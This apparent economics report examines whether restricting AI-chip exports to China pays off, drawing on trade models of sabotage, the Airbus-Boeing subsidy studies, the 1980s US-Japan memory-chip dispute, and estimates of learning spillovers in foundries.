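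A 25% cut of chip sales to China could be large. According to Fintool's summary, China's January block left orders for more than 2 million H200s unresolved, worth about $54 billion. That is roughly $27,000 a chip, and 25% of that price is $6,750. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Ya Libnan, and a 25% cut of those sales would be about $600 million.

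A flat 25% tax is unlikely to raise income the most. In the example, the best tax is $30 minus 0.6 times the chip margin. At a margin of $10, the best tax is $24, which leaves the rival only four units of sales and gives the country $920, slightly more than a ban would. At a margin of $30, the best tax is only $12. The more a country earns on each chip, the less it should discourage the sale, but a fixed percentage of the price takes more dollars from the chips that are most profitable to sell.

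The fee also replaced something close to a ban, so it should be compared with a ban rather than with free trade. Moving from a ban to the $15 tax raises income at any chip margin if the rival's own chips cost $15 more. If the rival has no substitute, it does so only when the margin is above $12.50. On income grounds, the fee is therefore better than a ban if Chinese chips are nearly good enough, but the case for a ban is much stronger if they are useless.

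### Why half-measures can backfire

Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, study restriction in a model with no rents. The American chip controls prompted the paper, which uses "sabotage" for any measure that lowers foreign productivity. In the basic model, two countries can each make many goods using only labour, competition keeps every price equal to cost, and buyers get each good from whichever country makes it more cheaply.

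Suppose workers earn $30 an hour at home and $10 an hour abroad. A good that takes one hour to make at home and two hours abroad costs $30 at home and $20 abroad, so the home country imports it. If sabotage raises the foreign time to two and a half hours, the good costs $25 abroad. The home country still imports it, but pays $5 more and gets nothing in return. If sabotage raises the foreign time to four hours, the good costs $40 abroad, and production moves to the home country, where the good costs $30.

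Home buyers now pay $10 more for that good than they did at first. But demand has shifted from foreign workers to home workers, so home wages rise relative to foreign wages, and the country's other imports become cheaper for its workers. Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. This gain can outweigh the extra cost of the sabotaged good.

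For a small group of goods, Liu and colleagues find that the terms-of-trade gain per dollar of spending affected is about 1/((1 + θ)(1 − Φ)), where Φ is the share of home spending that goes on imports and θ is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade responds to relative costs. The net gain is this amount minus the natural logarithm of home cost divided by foreign cost. If imports take a fifth of spending and θ is 4, the terms-of-trade gain is 0.25, so destroying foreign production raises home income only if the good costs less than about 28% more to make at home. The best targets are goods that the home country can already make almost as cheaply as the foreign country can.

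The paper then applies a fuller version of the model, with trade costs and with home and foreign varieties of each good, to semiconductors. In its data, the United States imports 57% of its chips, other countries buy 9% of theirs from the United States, and chips make up 0.5% of consumption. In this model, partly sabotaging foreign chipmaking lowers American real income, but destroying it completely raises American real income.

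With θ at 2, the paper's formula, applied to its own figures, implies that moving half of American chip imports back home lowers real income by about 0.03%, moving about 70% breaks even, and moving all of them raises income by about 0.19%. With θ at 4, the break-even point is about 97%, and moving all of them raises income by only about 0.02%. These gains are small for a policy that has to destroy the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as well as China's. The paper puts China's share of the world chip market at 22%, so wiping out Chinese chipmaking alone would be much closer to moving half of the imports, which lowers income.

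The chip-margin example has no such dip. There, any rise in the rival's costs immediately increases the home firm's profit, because the home firm already sells in the same market at a price above cost. In the sabotage model, a country gains nothing until production moves. Whether a leaky control on compute does some good or only raises prices therefore depends on whether AI developers earn rents.

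AI also differs from the goods in their model because the United States already leads in AI and exports it. The nearest equivalent is stopping a rival from catching up. Liu and colleagues cite Ralph Gomory, William Baumol and Paul Samuelson on how foreign progress can harm an exporter, and present sabotage as the reverse of that process.

The paper leaves out several things that matter for chips. Its model is static, so firms do not learn by producing. The paper notes that learning would be a further reason to sabotage an industry, which is true if the sabotaged country loses the experience and the home country gains it. The model also leaves out retaliation, though the paper notes that a "sabotage war" might lead to a real one. Sabotage costs nothing in the model, which therefore omits the profit that American firms lose on chips and machines they no longer sell. In slides on the paper,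 Liu and colleagues list allied countries and economies of scale as subjects for later work.

### Six conditions for restriction to pay

Together, these models imply that restricting compute raises national income when six conditions hold. The break-even margins below all come from the chip-margin example. Each condition can be met only in part, and the further one falls short, the more strongly the others must hold.

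1. Frontier AI earns large rents that last. If new developers would soon compete the $900 away, the country gives up its chip margin and gets nothing for it.

2. Home firms capture those rents, mostly from foreign customers. With three home firms competing against the one rival, the break-even margin for a complete cut-off falls from $25 to about $20. If all the customers live in the home country, it falls to $7.50, because they pay the higher price.

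3. The rival finds no early substitute for the input. At a chip margin of $20, a ban gains $100 a year while the rival has no chips and loses $175 a year once it can make its own at $15 more. If that takes the rival two years and the lost orders never return, the country has lost its whole gain about 14 months later.

4. Knowledge stays with the leader. A rival short of chips can still read published research, hire experienced staff or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If such methods halve a $15 handicap, the break-even margin falls from $11.25 to about $5.30.

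5. The gain on models exceeds the loss on chips, including lost scale. Losing the rival's orders can make chips dearer for home developers too. If this adds $2 to the home firm's unit cost, the break-even margin against a rival with $15-dearer chips falls from $11.25 to about $8.

6. The rival's government does not retaliate at much cost. Every $100 of damage takes $5 off the break-even margin, and the damage can fall on industries that have nothing to do with AI.

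## Fixed costs and learning in aircraft: Airbus and Boeing

Large airliners seemed to fit the profit-shifting models better than almost any other product. A maker must spend billions before it delivers the first aircraft of a new type, its costs then fall as its workers gain experience, and airlines buy only a few hundred aircraft a year. Economists also had a real policy to study, because in 1967 the British, French and German governments agreed to back a European twin-aisle airliner, the A300, which private investors would not finance alone. Airbus, the consortium that built it, delivered the first in 1974. Klepper (1994), in *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry*, puts European support for Airbus at $11 billion to $12 billion or more by about 1990.

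### How learning limits the number of makers

In the usual learning-curve formula, the Kth aircraft costs hK^(−g) to make, where h is the cost of the first one and g is the learning elasticity. Industry estimates in the 1980s put g at about 0.2, which means that unit cost falls by 13% each time output doubles, since 2^(−0.2) is about 0.87. A 20% fall per doubling requires an elasticity of about 0.32, although Klepper equates it with 0.2. Boeing's chief economist gave Irwin and Pavcnik a figure of about 20% per doubling, so the steeper curve may be more accurate.

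The table shows both curves for a type that costs $1.5 billion to develop and whose 100th aircraft costs $50 million to make.

| Aircraft built | Development cost per aircraft | Cost of the latest, elasticity 0.2 | Cost of the latest, elasticity 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15.0m | $50.0m | $50.0m |
| 200 | $7.5m | $43.5m | $40.0m |
| 400 | $3.8m | $37.9m | $32.0m |
| 800 | $1.9m | $33.0m | $25.6m |

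Even on the flatter learning curve, a maker that has built 400 aircraft can build the next one for $12 million less than a maker that has built 100. If two firms split sales of 800 aircraft, development also has to be paid for twice.

In the early 1970s, two American makers, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, launched competing three-engined wide-bodies, the L-1011 and the DC-10 respectively. The market was small, and both companies lost heavily. Lockheed then left the civil market. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, conclude that the world market never supports more than two makers of closely competing aircraft, and might support only one without government help.

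High barriers to entry did not guarantee high profits, though. Irwin and Pavcnik used the prices and sales of wide-bodied aircraft to estimate the average gap between price and marginal cost. Ignoring learning, they found that it fell from 36% of the price in the early 1970s to 15% in the late 1990s. Aircraft makers have to recover their development costs from that gap. Irwin and Pavcnik's estimates were similar whether they assumed that firms compete on price or on quantity.

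The advantage from experience may also be short-lived. Irwin and Pavcnik cite Lanier Benkard's finding, from detailed labour data, that Lockheed had achieved most of its learning on the L-1011 after about 80 aircraft. Boeing builds that many of most of its types within two or three years, and Airbus within four or five. Airlines' existing fleets protected the American makers for longer. Klepper notes that airlines hesitated to buy the A300 because its parts, maintenance and training did not match those of the aircraft they already flew.

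### The A300 against the 767

The A300 had no close competitor until Boeing delivered its first 767 in 1982. Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition between the two aircraft. They treated the aircraft as identical, gave each firm a development cost of $1.5 billion and a learning elasticity of 0.2, and assumed that sales would end in 1998. Each year the firms chose how many aircraft to sell, as in the quantity model.

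Airbus had to repay its government loans only if it made a profit. Baldwin and Krugman therefore treated the governments as shareholders who would accept a return below the market rate, even zero. They set the remaining numbers so that the simulation matched 1984, when the two firms sold 48 aircraft at about $50 million each and Airbus had about 40% of the market. This required setting Airbus's production costs 17% higher than Boeing's at equal output. Airbus also sells fewer aircraft in the simulation, 398 against 573, so by the end of production its unit cost is about 26% above Boeing's.

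They then removed Airbus and ran the model again, assuming airlines would have waited for the 767. Boeing's price in 1984 would have been $69 million instead of $50 million. The table compares the two runs in billions of 1974 dollars, with future gains and losses discounted at 5% a year.

| | Gain to buyers of aircraft | Change for taxpayers or makers | Net effect of Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | +1.43 | −1.47 (subsidy) | −0.04 |
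| United States | +2.30 | −5.28 (Boeing's profits) | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | +1.81 | 0 | +1.81 |
| World | +5.54 | −6.75 | −1.21 |

The subsidy was far below the $10 billion to $12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested. In the entry game, a subsidy keeps the rival out, but Boeing built the 767 anyway. Any gain to Europe came from cheaper aircraft, a benefit that the simplest profit-shifting models leave out because they assume that firms export everything they make.

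Europe's result is so close to zero that small changes in the assumptions reverse it. At a discount rate of 3%, Europe gains about $0.6 billion, and at 10% it loses about $0.9 billion, because the governments paid early and airlines benefited later. The demand elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price, matters just as much. Baldwin and Krugman had no direct estimate and used 2. At 1.57, the subsidy costs $0.3 billion and European buyers gain almost $2 billion; at 2.5, it costs about $2 billion and they gain about $1 billion. The United States loses at all three elasticities.

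Whether Europe gains or loses in Baldwin and Krugman's study can depend on how they divide buyers by region. They assign 25.9% of buyers' gains to Europe, based on demand in the early 1980s, which leaves Europe with a net loss. At 26.6%, Europe would have broken even.

In a published comment, the economist Richard Harris objected that the study treats Boeing as unsubsidised, although many people outside the United States thought American military contracts paid part of its research costs. If they did, some of Boeing's lost profits would have been a return on public money.

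### What would have replaced Airbus

In another comment, Catherine Mann of the World Bank asked whether McDonnell Douglas would have entered the market for medium-range wide-bodies if Airbus had not. Baldwin and Krugman assume that Boeing would have had that market to itself. If McDonnell Douglas had entered, Boeing could not have charged $69 million, so airlines would have gained less from Airbus and Boeing would have lost less profit.

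Klepper's 1994 simulation, which followed his 1990 paper on Airbus's entry, covers short-range narrow-bodies, medium-range wide-bodies and long-range wide-bodies. It assumes that Airbus and Boeing have the same technology and that their costs differ only because they started at different times and so have different amounts of experience. Each firm chooses its capacity for the years 1987 to 2006. Airbus ends the period slightly short of breaking even on everything it has built since the start, while Boeing earns a profit of 12.6% of its revenue.

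Klepper compared this outcome first with a Boeing monopoly and then with two equally experienced American makers. The table gives the effect of Airbus's entry in billions of 1986 dollars.

| Region | Compared with a Boeing monopoly | Compared with two equal American makers |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | +7.7 | −3.7 |
| North America | −95.0 | +10.6 |
| Rest of the world | +13.6 | −1.0 |
| World | −73.6 | +5.9 |

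The sign in every row changes with the comparison. Compared with a Boeing monopoly, Airbus lowers prices for everyone but costs Boeing most of its profits. Compared with two equal American makers, Airbus leaves Boeing with a larger share of the market. Boeing then gains more experience than either equal maker would have, which lowers its costs, and it keeps most of the saving as profit.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Klepper could not find an equilibrium using the low demand elasticities the evidence suggested, so he used higher ones. Heather Hazard, commenting on the paper, pointed out that firms in his model charge profitable prices when demand is unexpectedly high. Yet in 1989 the three big makers had thin margins despite holding orders worth an estimated $133 billion.

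Damien Neven and Paul Seabright estimated in 1995 that Airbus had lowered aircraft prices by only 3.5%, compared with the 28% that Baldwin and Krugman's figures imply for 1984. They also found that Boeing lost heavily, Europe gained and the world as a whole lost. Such a small price cut saves airlines little, so Europe's gain probably came mostly from Airbus's profits, as the profit-shifting theory would predict.

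Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, which makes it more plausible that Boeing would have had a monopoly in later decades without Airbus. But McDonnell Douglas might have survived if Airbus had not taken some of its customers.

Reversing the sign of the American figures gives an estimate of what a leading country gains if a foreign rival never appears. The gain is about $3 billion in 1974 dollars in Baldwin and Krugman's study and $95 billion in 1986 dollars in Klepper's monopoly comparison, which covers many more aircraft. If two equal American makers would share the market without Airbus, the United States loses $10.6 billion by keeping Airbus out. American AI has several strong developers, so the $95 billion figure for a Boeing monopoly is a poor guide to what the United States could gain by restricting compute.

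### When weakening one rival helps another

Neven and Seabright also found that weakening one rival can help a third firm. When experience lowers costs, a leader that loses sales to a newcomer also loses part of its cost advantage over every other firm.

Suppose the price is again $100 minus $1 for every unit on sale. The leader's first unit costs $60.40 and each further unit costs $1.20 less than the one before, while a smaller firm's units cost $40 each. The leader makes 30 units and the smaller firm makes 15, so the price is $55. A government then pays a newcomer to sell three units. The leader cuts its output to 25, because each lost sale raises the cost of its next unit, and the smaller firm expands to 16. The price rises to $56. The leader's profit falls from $360 to $250, while the smaller firm's rises from $225 to $256.

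The learning in this example is very steep. If the leader's unit cost were constant, the newcomer would take sales from both firms.

An export control can help a third firm even without learning. Suppose that three AI developers, one at home, one in the targeted country and one elsewhere, each have a cost of $40 a unit. Each sells 15 units at $55 and earns $225. If the control forces the targeted developer to use chips that raise its cost by $15 a unit, its sales fall to 3.75 units. The home and third-country developers each sell 18.75 units and earn about $352.

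The home developer gains $127, compared with $225 when there were only two firms. The developer in the third country also gains $127, without giving up any chip sales. If the third developer uses its own chips, the break-even chip margin for the ban falls from $11.25 to about $8.40. If it buys chips from the home country, its extra orders bring the margin back to $11.25, so a government that restricts compute has a reason to care where the third developer buys its chips.

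### The 1992 agreement and the threat of retaliation

Airbus launched the A320, a narrow-body aircraft, in the 1980s, and competition with Boeing intensified. When Air India cancelled an order for Boeing 757s after Airbus offered it steep discounts on the A320, the US government threatened trade penalties. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit direct government support to 33% of a new aircraft's development cost. They also banned production subsidies, limited indirect support through military programmes and required Airbus to repay its loans as it sold each aircraft.

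Irwin and Pavcnik compared aircraft prices before and after the agreement, using data from 1985 to 1998. After allowing for economic growth, the oil price, market concentration and a time trend, they found that prices rose by about 3.7%. Boeing's prices rose about as much as Airbus's. In their model of the wide-body market, an increase of about 5% in both firms' marginal costs would raise prices by a similar amount. The result suggests that airlines had been receiving much of the benefit of the subsidies. But the agreement covered the whole industry at once, so they had no unaffected aircraft makers for comparison, and another change around 1992 could explain part of the rise.

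Klepper's simulations suggest why governments might want such a truce. A $14 billion production subsidy for Airbus would take many sales from Boeing, but a 3% American subsidy, costing about $4 billion, would restore Boeing's output. Airbus would still earn $10 billion more than with no subsidies, so Europe would be $4 billion worse off after paying for its subsidy. The American response costs less because Boeing has lower costs. Klepper concludes that a credible threat to retaliate should deter the government of a follower firm from subsidising it.

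### Tariffs, a truce and a new loan

The 1992 agreement did not last. In 2004 the United States and the European Union (EU) brought parallel cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled against both. It found that European government loans to Airbus and American measures including Washington State tax breaks for Boeing were unlawful support. The WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year later (Air Freight News, *US and EU near deadline on $11.5 billion tariffs*).

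Much of the cost fell on people outside the aircraft industry, because the tariffs covered goods such as cheese, wine, tobacco and tractors. According to EUbusiness, American importers paid about $2.2 billion in duties and European importers about $1.1 billion.

In June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years, partly, according to DW, to let Airbus and Boeing concentrate on Comac, China's state-owned aircraft maker. The EU extended its suspension from 11 July 2026, noting that Washington had not reimposed its own tariffs (MLex, *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute*, 2026). That same week President Trump decided against separate tariffs on aircraft, engines and parts and ordered negotiations instead (Desrochers, *Trump decides against tariffs on aircraft and parts*, 2026).

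The dispute over subsidies has since resumed. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, agreed to lend Airbus €3 billion ($3.4 billion) for research and development. In July Boeing asked Washington to press for details. On 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office still had no details and that the loan might break the 2021 truce (Rogelberg, 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). An EU spokesperson replied that Brussels was "fully committed" to the truce (Naharnet, 2026, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*).

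### How far the aircraft case applies to chips

The Airbus studies measure what happens when governments subsidise a follower, whereas chip controls are a leader's attempt to hold a follower back. Subsidising Airbus cost European taxpayers money but made aircraft cheaper for airlines everywhere. Chip controls reduce sales for the leader's chipmakers and, if they work, make AI services more expensive for customers.

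The United States could have restricted engine sales to Airbus, a policy closer to a chip control. Klepper puts engines at 20% to 30% of an aircraft's value, and the first A300s flew with American ones. Washington did deny General Electric a jet-engine licence in 1972, but otherwise its policy towards Airbus relied on complaints, tariffs and negotiation. The studies therefore do not estimate how much Boeing would have gained if Airbus had been unable to buy American engines, or how quickly Europe would have developed its own.

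Airbus shows how long governments may support a follower that is losing money. It sold few A300s before 1979, and Baldwin and Krugman, writing in 1988, noted that it had lost money consistently since its founding. Its governments kept funding new types of aircraft. A country that expects export controls to drive a state-backed rival out of the market assumes that the rival's government will be less patient than Airbus's backers were. Around 1990 Boeing had more than half of the market for large airliners, Airbus had 30% to 35%, and McDonnell Douglas had the rest. In 2025 Airbus delivered about 790 airliners and Boeing about 600.

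## Learning and its spread to rivals: the chip disputes of the 1980s

In the aircraft studies, each maker learns only from the aircraft it builds. In chipmaking, one firm's experience may lower another's costs, because engineers change jobs, firms share customers and toolmakers, and a firm can photograph a rival's chip to see its layout. Policy depends on how much learning spreads, because a subsidy that also helps foreign rivals learn is worth less to the country that pays for it. Much of the evidence comes from memory chips, the subject of a trade dispute between the United States and Japan in the 1980s.

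### How Japanese firms took the memory market

Dynamic random access memory chips, or DRAMs, hold the data a computer is working on. DRAMs of the same capacity from different firms are almost interchangeable, so firms compete mainly on price. A new generation with four times the capacity arrived about every three years, from the 4K chip in 1973, which stored about 4,000 bits, to the 256K chip in 1982. When a factory starts on a new generation, up to 95% of its chips may fail. Engineers find the causes largely by trial and error, and the share of working chips then rises steeply.

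The American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, attributes much of the change to investment. American chipmakers held back after the slump of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese firms filled the gap and had 40% of the 16K DRAM market by 1979. They kept investing through the next slump and had 70% of the 64K market by the end of 1981. Most were large electronics companies with close ties to banks, so they could keep building factories while they lost money. Their chips were also better, and in 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative reported far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones.

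The American industry blamed the Japanese government. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, did put $200 million into a joint research programme between 1976 and 1979, but Irwin considers its formal support modest. In 1986 the US government spent about ten times as much on chip research as Japan's did, mostly for defence.

American firms also complained that they could not sell in Japan. Japan had lifted most formal restrictions by 1975, but the American share of its market barely changed. The ten largest Japanese chipmakers bought about half of all the chips used in Japan, and they tended to trade with each other. American officials disagreed about whether this was a trade barrier or just a habit of doing business.

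Fifteen American firms had once made 4K DRAMs. By the end of 1985, Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American firms still making DRAMs for sale to others, although IBM made them for its own computers.

### Price floors and a 20% share

Memory prices collapsed in 1985, and American firms filed a series of trade complaints. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked Washington to act against Japan's market barriers. Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping 64K DRAMs, and Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor made the same charge about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. The Commerce Department then opened its own case on newer DRAMs. To test for dumping, it compared each Japanese firm's prices in the United States with its estimate of the firm's costs plus a profit of at least 8%. Its preliminary dumping margins in that case averaged about 40%.

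Ordinary pricing can look like dumping under a cost test of this kind when firms learn by producing. Suppose a chip costs $5 to make today, and making a million more this quarter will cut the cost of each of the next 20 million by 10 cents. The extra million chips save $2 million in later production costs, or $2 each, so their true cost is $3. A firm can sell them at $4, below today's cost, and still gain.

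Japan settled on 30 July 1986, just before the Commerce Department was due to issue its final findings. Under the agreement, the department set a price floor every quarter for the DRAMs and EPROMs that each Japanese firm sold in the United States. Japan also agreed to monitor its firms' export prices elsewhere, because American chipmakers feared that cheap chips would go to their other markets instead. A secret letter recorded that the American industry expected foreign firms to supply slightly more than 20% of Japan's chip market within five years, up from 8.5% at the time.

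The two governments soon disagreed about what Japan had promised. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration said $135 million of this was a response to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. The United States lifted the dumping-related tariffs within the year but kept the rest until the two governments revised the agreement in 1991.

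### The 16K chip with an open Japanese market

The 16K chip was the first that Japanese firms exported on a large scale. In *Market Access and International Competition*, Baldwin and Krugman (1986) simulated what would have happened if Japan's market had been open. In their model, each firm chooses its factory capacity once, for the whole life of the chip. The factory makes batches at a constant rate, and the number of working chips per batch is proportional to the number of batches made so far raised to the power 0.39. A firm with twice the capacity therefore makes about 2.6 times as many chips, each at about 24% lower cost.

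Baldwin and Krugman took the demand elasticity, 1.8, and the transport cost, 5%, from earlier work. They modeled the industry as six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. They had no direct data on costs, so they assumed that every firm just broke even, which makes a firm's average cost equal to the average price it received. By this estimate, American firms would have had costs about 6% lower than Japanese firms at the same output. But each Japanese firm sold about 16% more chips than each American firm, and its marginal cost was slightly lower, at $1.04 against $1.05.

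American firms sold fewer chips in Japan than their behaviour elsewhere would predict. A 26% tariff would have produced the same shortfall, so Baldwin and Krugman treated Japan's closed market as a tariff of that size. Their model combines the United States with the rest of the world outside Japan. They ran it with the tariff, then without it, and then with both sides imposing 100% tariffs.

| | Japan closed (actual) | Japan open | Both closed |
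|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Price outside Japan | $1.47 | $1.30 | $1.49 |
| Price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 | $2.19 |

With an open market, no Japanese firm would have entered. Japanese firms made about 69% of their sales at home. Losing half of those sales would have raised a firm's average cost by about 13%, more than twice the cost gap it started with. The higher costs would have reduced its sales further, at home and abroad, which would have raised its costs again. Protecting the home market therefore promoted exports.

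Closing its market still cost Japan more than it gained. Japanese chip users paid $1.47 instead of $1.37, and the firms only broke even, so no profits offset the buyers' loss. Opening the market would have raised Japan's total benefit from the chip (buyers' gains plus profits) by about 6% and the benefit elsewhere by about 11%. Everyone was worse off in the run with both markets closed, where the price was $2.19 and Japanese buyers' gains were about 27% lower than they actually were.

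With economies of scale as strong as Baldwin and Krugman assumed, Cournot competition leaves room for only two firms, but nine firms each had more than 5% of the market. To make their model fit, they had to add a strained assumption that firms limited their sales, as if an American firm expected each extra chip it sold at home to add 3.8 chips to total sales. If economies of scale were weaker than they assumed, protection would have mattered less to Japan's success.

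They also left out any benefit that one chipmaker's experience brought to other Japanese firms. If that benefit was large and stayed in Japan, the policy might have left the country better off after all.

### Whether learning stops at the border

The American scholars Michael Borrus, Laura Tyson and John Zysman wrote in 1986 that Japan's policies and industrial structure kept critically important spillovers from "diffusing internationally". Irwin and Klenow (1994) tested such claims in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, using the quarterly sales of 32 firms across seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992.

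They had no cost data either, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. If firms compete by choosing quantities, a firm's marginal cost, as a share of the price, is one minus the ratio of its market share to the demand elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.8, a firm with 18% of the market has a cost of 90% of the price, and one with 9% has a cost of 95%. The inferred cost already subtracts the future savings from producing more today.

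Irwin and Klenow then estimated what kind of experience best explained the fall in costs. They counted a firm's own past output in full, each chip made by another firm in the same country as some fraction, and each foreign chip as another fraction. If firms learned only from their own production, both fractions would be zero. If learning spread fully within a country but not abroad, the domestic fraction would be one and the foreign fraction zero.

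On average, costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. (Baldwin and Krugman's curve implies about 18%, because they used the 28% in the government report they relied on as an elasticity.) A chip made by a domestic rival added 0.28 as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, and a foreign rival's chip added 0.32 as much, so a firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a rival's. For every type of chip, the data were inconsistent with both purely internal learning and purely national learning. Japanese firms did not learn faster than others.

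Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips, its domestic rivals 20 million and foreign firms 40 million. Its experience is equivalent to making 10 + 5.6 + 12.8 = 28.4 million chips itself. Almost two-thirds of that comes from rivals, and learning from them makes the firm's costs about 29% lower than if it had learned only from its own production.

These estimates weaken the case for national support. Learning inside a firm does not by itself justify a subsidy, because the firm already has a reason to produce more now to cut its later costs. Learning by rivals is a better justification, since the firm ignores that benefit, but here foreign rivals learned as much as domestic ones. If a subsidy led the firm in the example to make 10 million more chips, a domestic rival would learn as much as from making 2.8 million itself, and a foreign rival as much as from making 3.2 million. Any lead was also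 likely to be brief, because each generation lasted three to five years and experience with one clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases.

The same arithmetic applies to holding a rival back. If a restriction had halved foreign output in the example, the firm would have lost 6.4 million chips' worth of experience. To keep its costs from rising, it would have needed to win 6.4 million of the 20 million sales that foreign firms lost, or somewhat fewer if its domestic rivals also gained sales.

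Irwin and Klenow's method assumes that firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and it cannot show how knowledge spread. If firms paid for that knowledge, through joint ventures or by hiring each other's engineers, even the spillovers would not justify a subsidy. For two of the eight chip types Irwin and Klenow tested (counting two versions of the 16K), the data were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable domestic advantage.

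Other studies agree in part. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that EPROM makers also learned mostly from their own output, and that they learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. But he found that experience carried over strongly from one chip generation to the next, which would make a lead last longer, and he found some evidence that Japanese firms learned faster. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces learning to deliberate efforts to raise yields. It also finds that a firm loses some of its knowledge when it moves a new process out of the plant that developed it, which suggests that rivals would find some of that knowledge hard to copy.

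### Who gained from the price floors

The Commerce Department based its first price floors on old production data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheaper elsewhere, and traders were rumored to be buying them in Asia and smuggling them in from Canada or Mexico. A car trunk could hold about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer $40,000 or more.

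MITI could not easily police prices, so it pressed firms to produce less. In February 1987 it recommended a 10% cut in output. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who had championed the chipmakers' cause, later acknowledged that the agreement in effect required "a government-led cartel". Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement affected the market for 64K and 256K chips about as much as a 25% rise in Japanese firms' costs would have. For the 1M chip, which was just entering production, the equivalent rise was about 6%.

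In the earlier quantity and price examples, raising a rival's costs increased the home firm's profit, but few American memory chip makers were left to benefit. Micron did well, earning $106 million on sales of $446 million in 1989. American computer makers, however, had to pay more for chips, which had grown from 6.4% of the value of their output in 1982 to 15% in 1986. A tariff would have raised revenue for the US Treasury, whereas under the agreement the extra money from higher prices went to Japanese chipmakers.

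Computer makers had not expected the price floors to take effect. After DRAM prices soared in 1988, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem set up a lobby against the floors, and the 1991 revision of the US-Japan semiconductor agreement dropped them.

Higher prices also helped firms in other countries. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, argue that the agreement made entry profitable for new chipmakers, many of which had government support. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999, and by 2000 Samsung and Hyundai were among the ten largest chip companies. Like the third aircraft maker and the third AI developer in the earlier examples, the Korean firms gained from a restriction on someone else. They would probably have made some of these gains anyway, since Samsung and Hyundai had subsidised credit and were already investing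 in memory.

The American industry recovered mostly outside DRAMs. The table, from Bown and Wang's list, shows the home countries of the ten largest chip companies by sales.

| Year | United States | Japan | South Korea | Europe and Taiwan | Largest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Texas Instruments |
| 1990 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | NEC |
| 2000 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Intel |
| 2020 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Intel |

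Intel had left the DRAM business by the end of 1985 and concentrated on other products, especially computer processors. The price floors covered its EPROMs but not its processors. The U.S. government also paid just under half of the roughly $200 million annual budget of Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987. Irwin and Klenow (1996) thought it extremely difficult to test how much Sematech contributed to the recovery.

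Economists disagree about the agreement as a whole. Irwin, who worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute, describes how a small industry got the government to take up its grievance. Once Washington had signed, its credibility was at stake, so even agencies that had opposed the agreement supported the tariffs that enforced it. This is close to Krugman's fear that special interests would control trade policy. Kenneth Flamm, who studied memory-chip pricing in detail, was also critical. He showed that firms may sell below cost during a normal product cycle, and blamed MITI's guidance on output and investment for part of the later price rise.

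Tyson, who went on to chair President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, was more favourable in *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992). She accepted that the price floors had caused harm but defended the market-share target, because import targets add competitors to a market while export limits remove them. Critics replied that governments should not fix market shares. The foreign share of Japan's market did reach 20.2% at the end of 1992, but the rise is weak evidence that the target worked, because demand in Japan may have shifted towards the computer chips in which American firms were strongest.

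### Learning in today's foundries

Chipmaking has changed since Irwin and Klenow's data ended, and many companies now only design chips and pay foundries, factories that make chips for other firms, to produce them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates learning in these foundries from 17,089 survey responses in which chip designers reported the prices and quantities of their orders between 2004 and 2019. The data cover about a fifth of the silicon wafers that foundries made for such designers, and the study excludes memory chips.

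Like Irwin and Klenow, they inferred costs from prices. The learning rate they found depends heavily on which output counts as experience. If only a foundry's own output of the same type of chip counts, costs fall by 4.5% each time experience doubles. The figure rises to 12.4% if the foundry's output of other types also counts, and to 22.3% if foreign foundries' output counts too.

The estimate rises because of how the followers priced their wafers. When Chinese foundries entered the market for 90-nanometre wafers, their prices started well below those of Taiwan and Japan and then fell slowly. If Chinese foundries had already learned from the leaders, they would start with lower costs and have less left to gain, which would explain both the low starting prices and the slow fall. The slow fall alone would suggest little learning. Early subsidies could also explain the low starting prices,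 and Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule them out, but they found the same pattern among followers in other countries.

In the preferred estimate, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad. Foreign production still adds a lot to its learning, because the rest of the world makes far more wafers than any one foundry. Suppose a foundry has made 10,000 wafers of one type while foreign foundries have made 100,000. Leaving aside its other products, its experience is equivalent to making about 24,000 wafers itself, and its unit cost is about 27% lower than if it had learned only from its own production.

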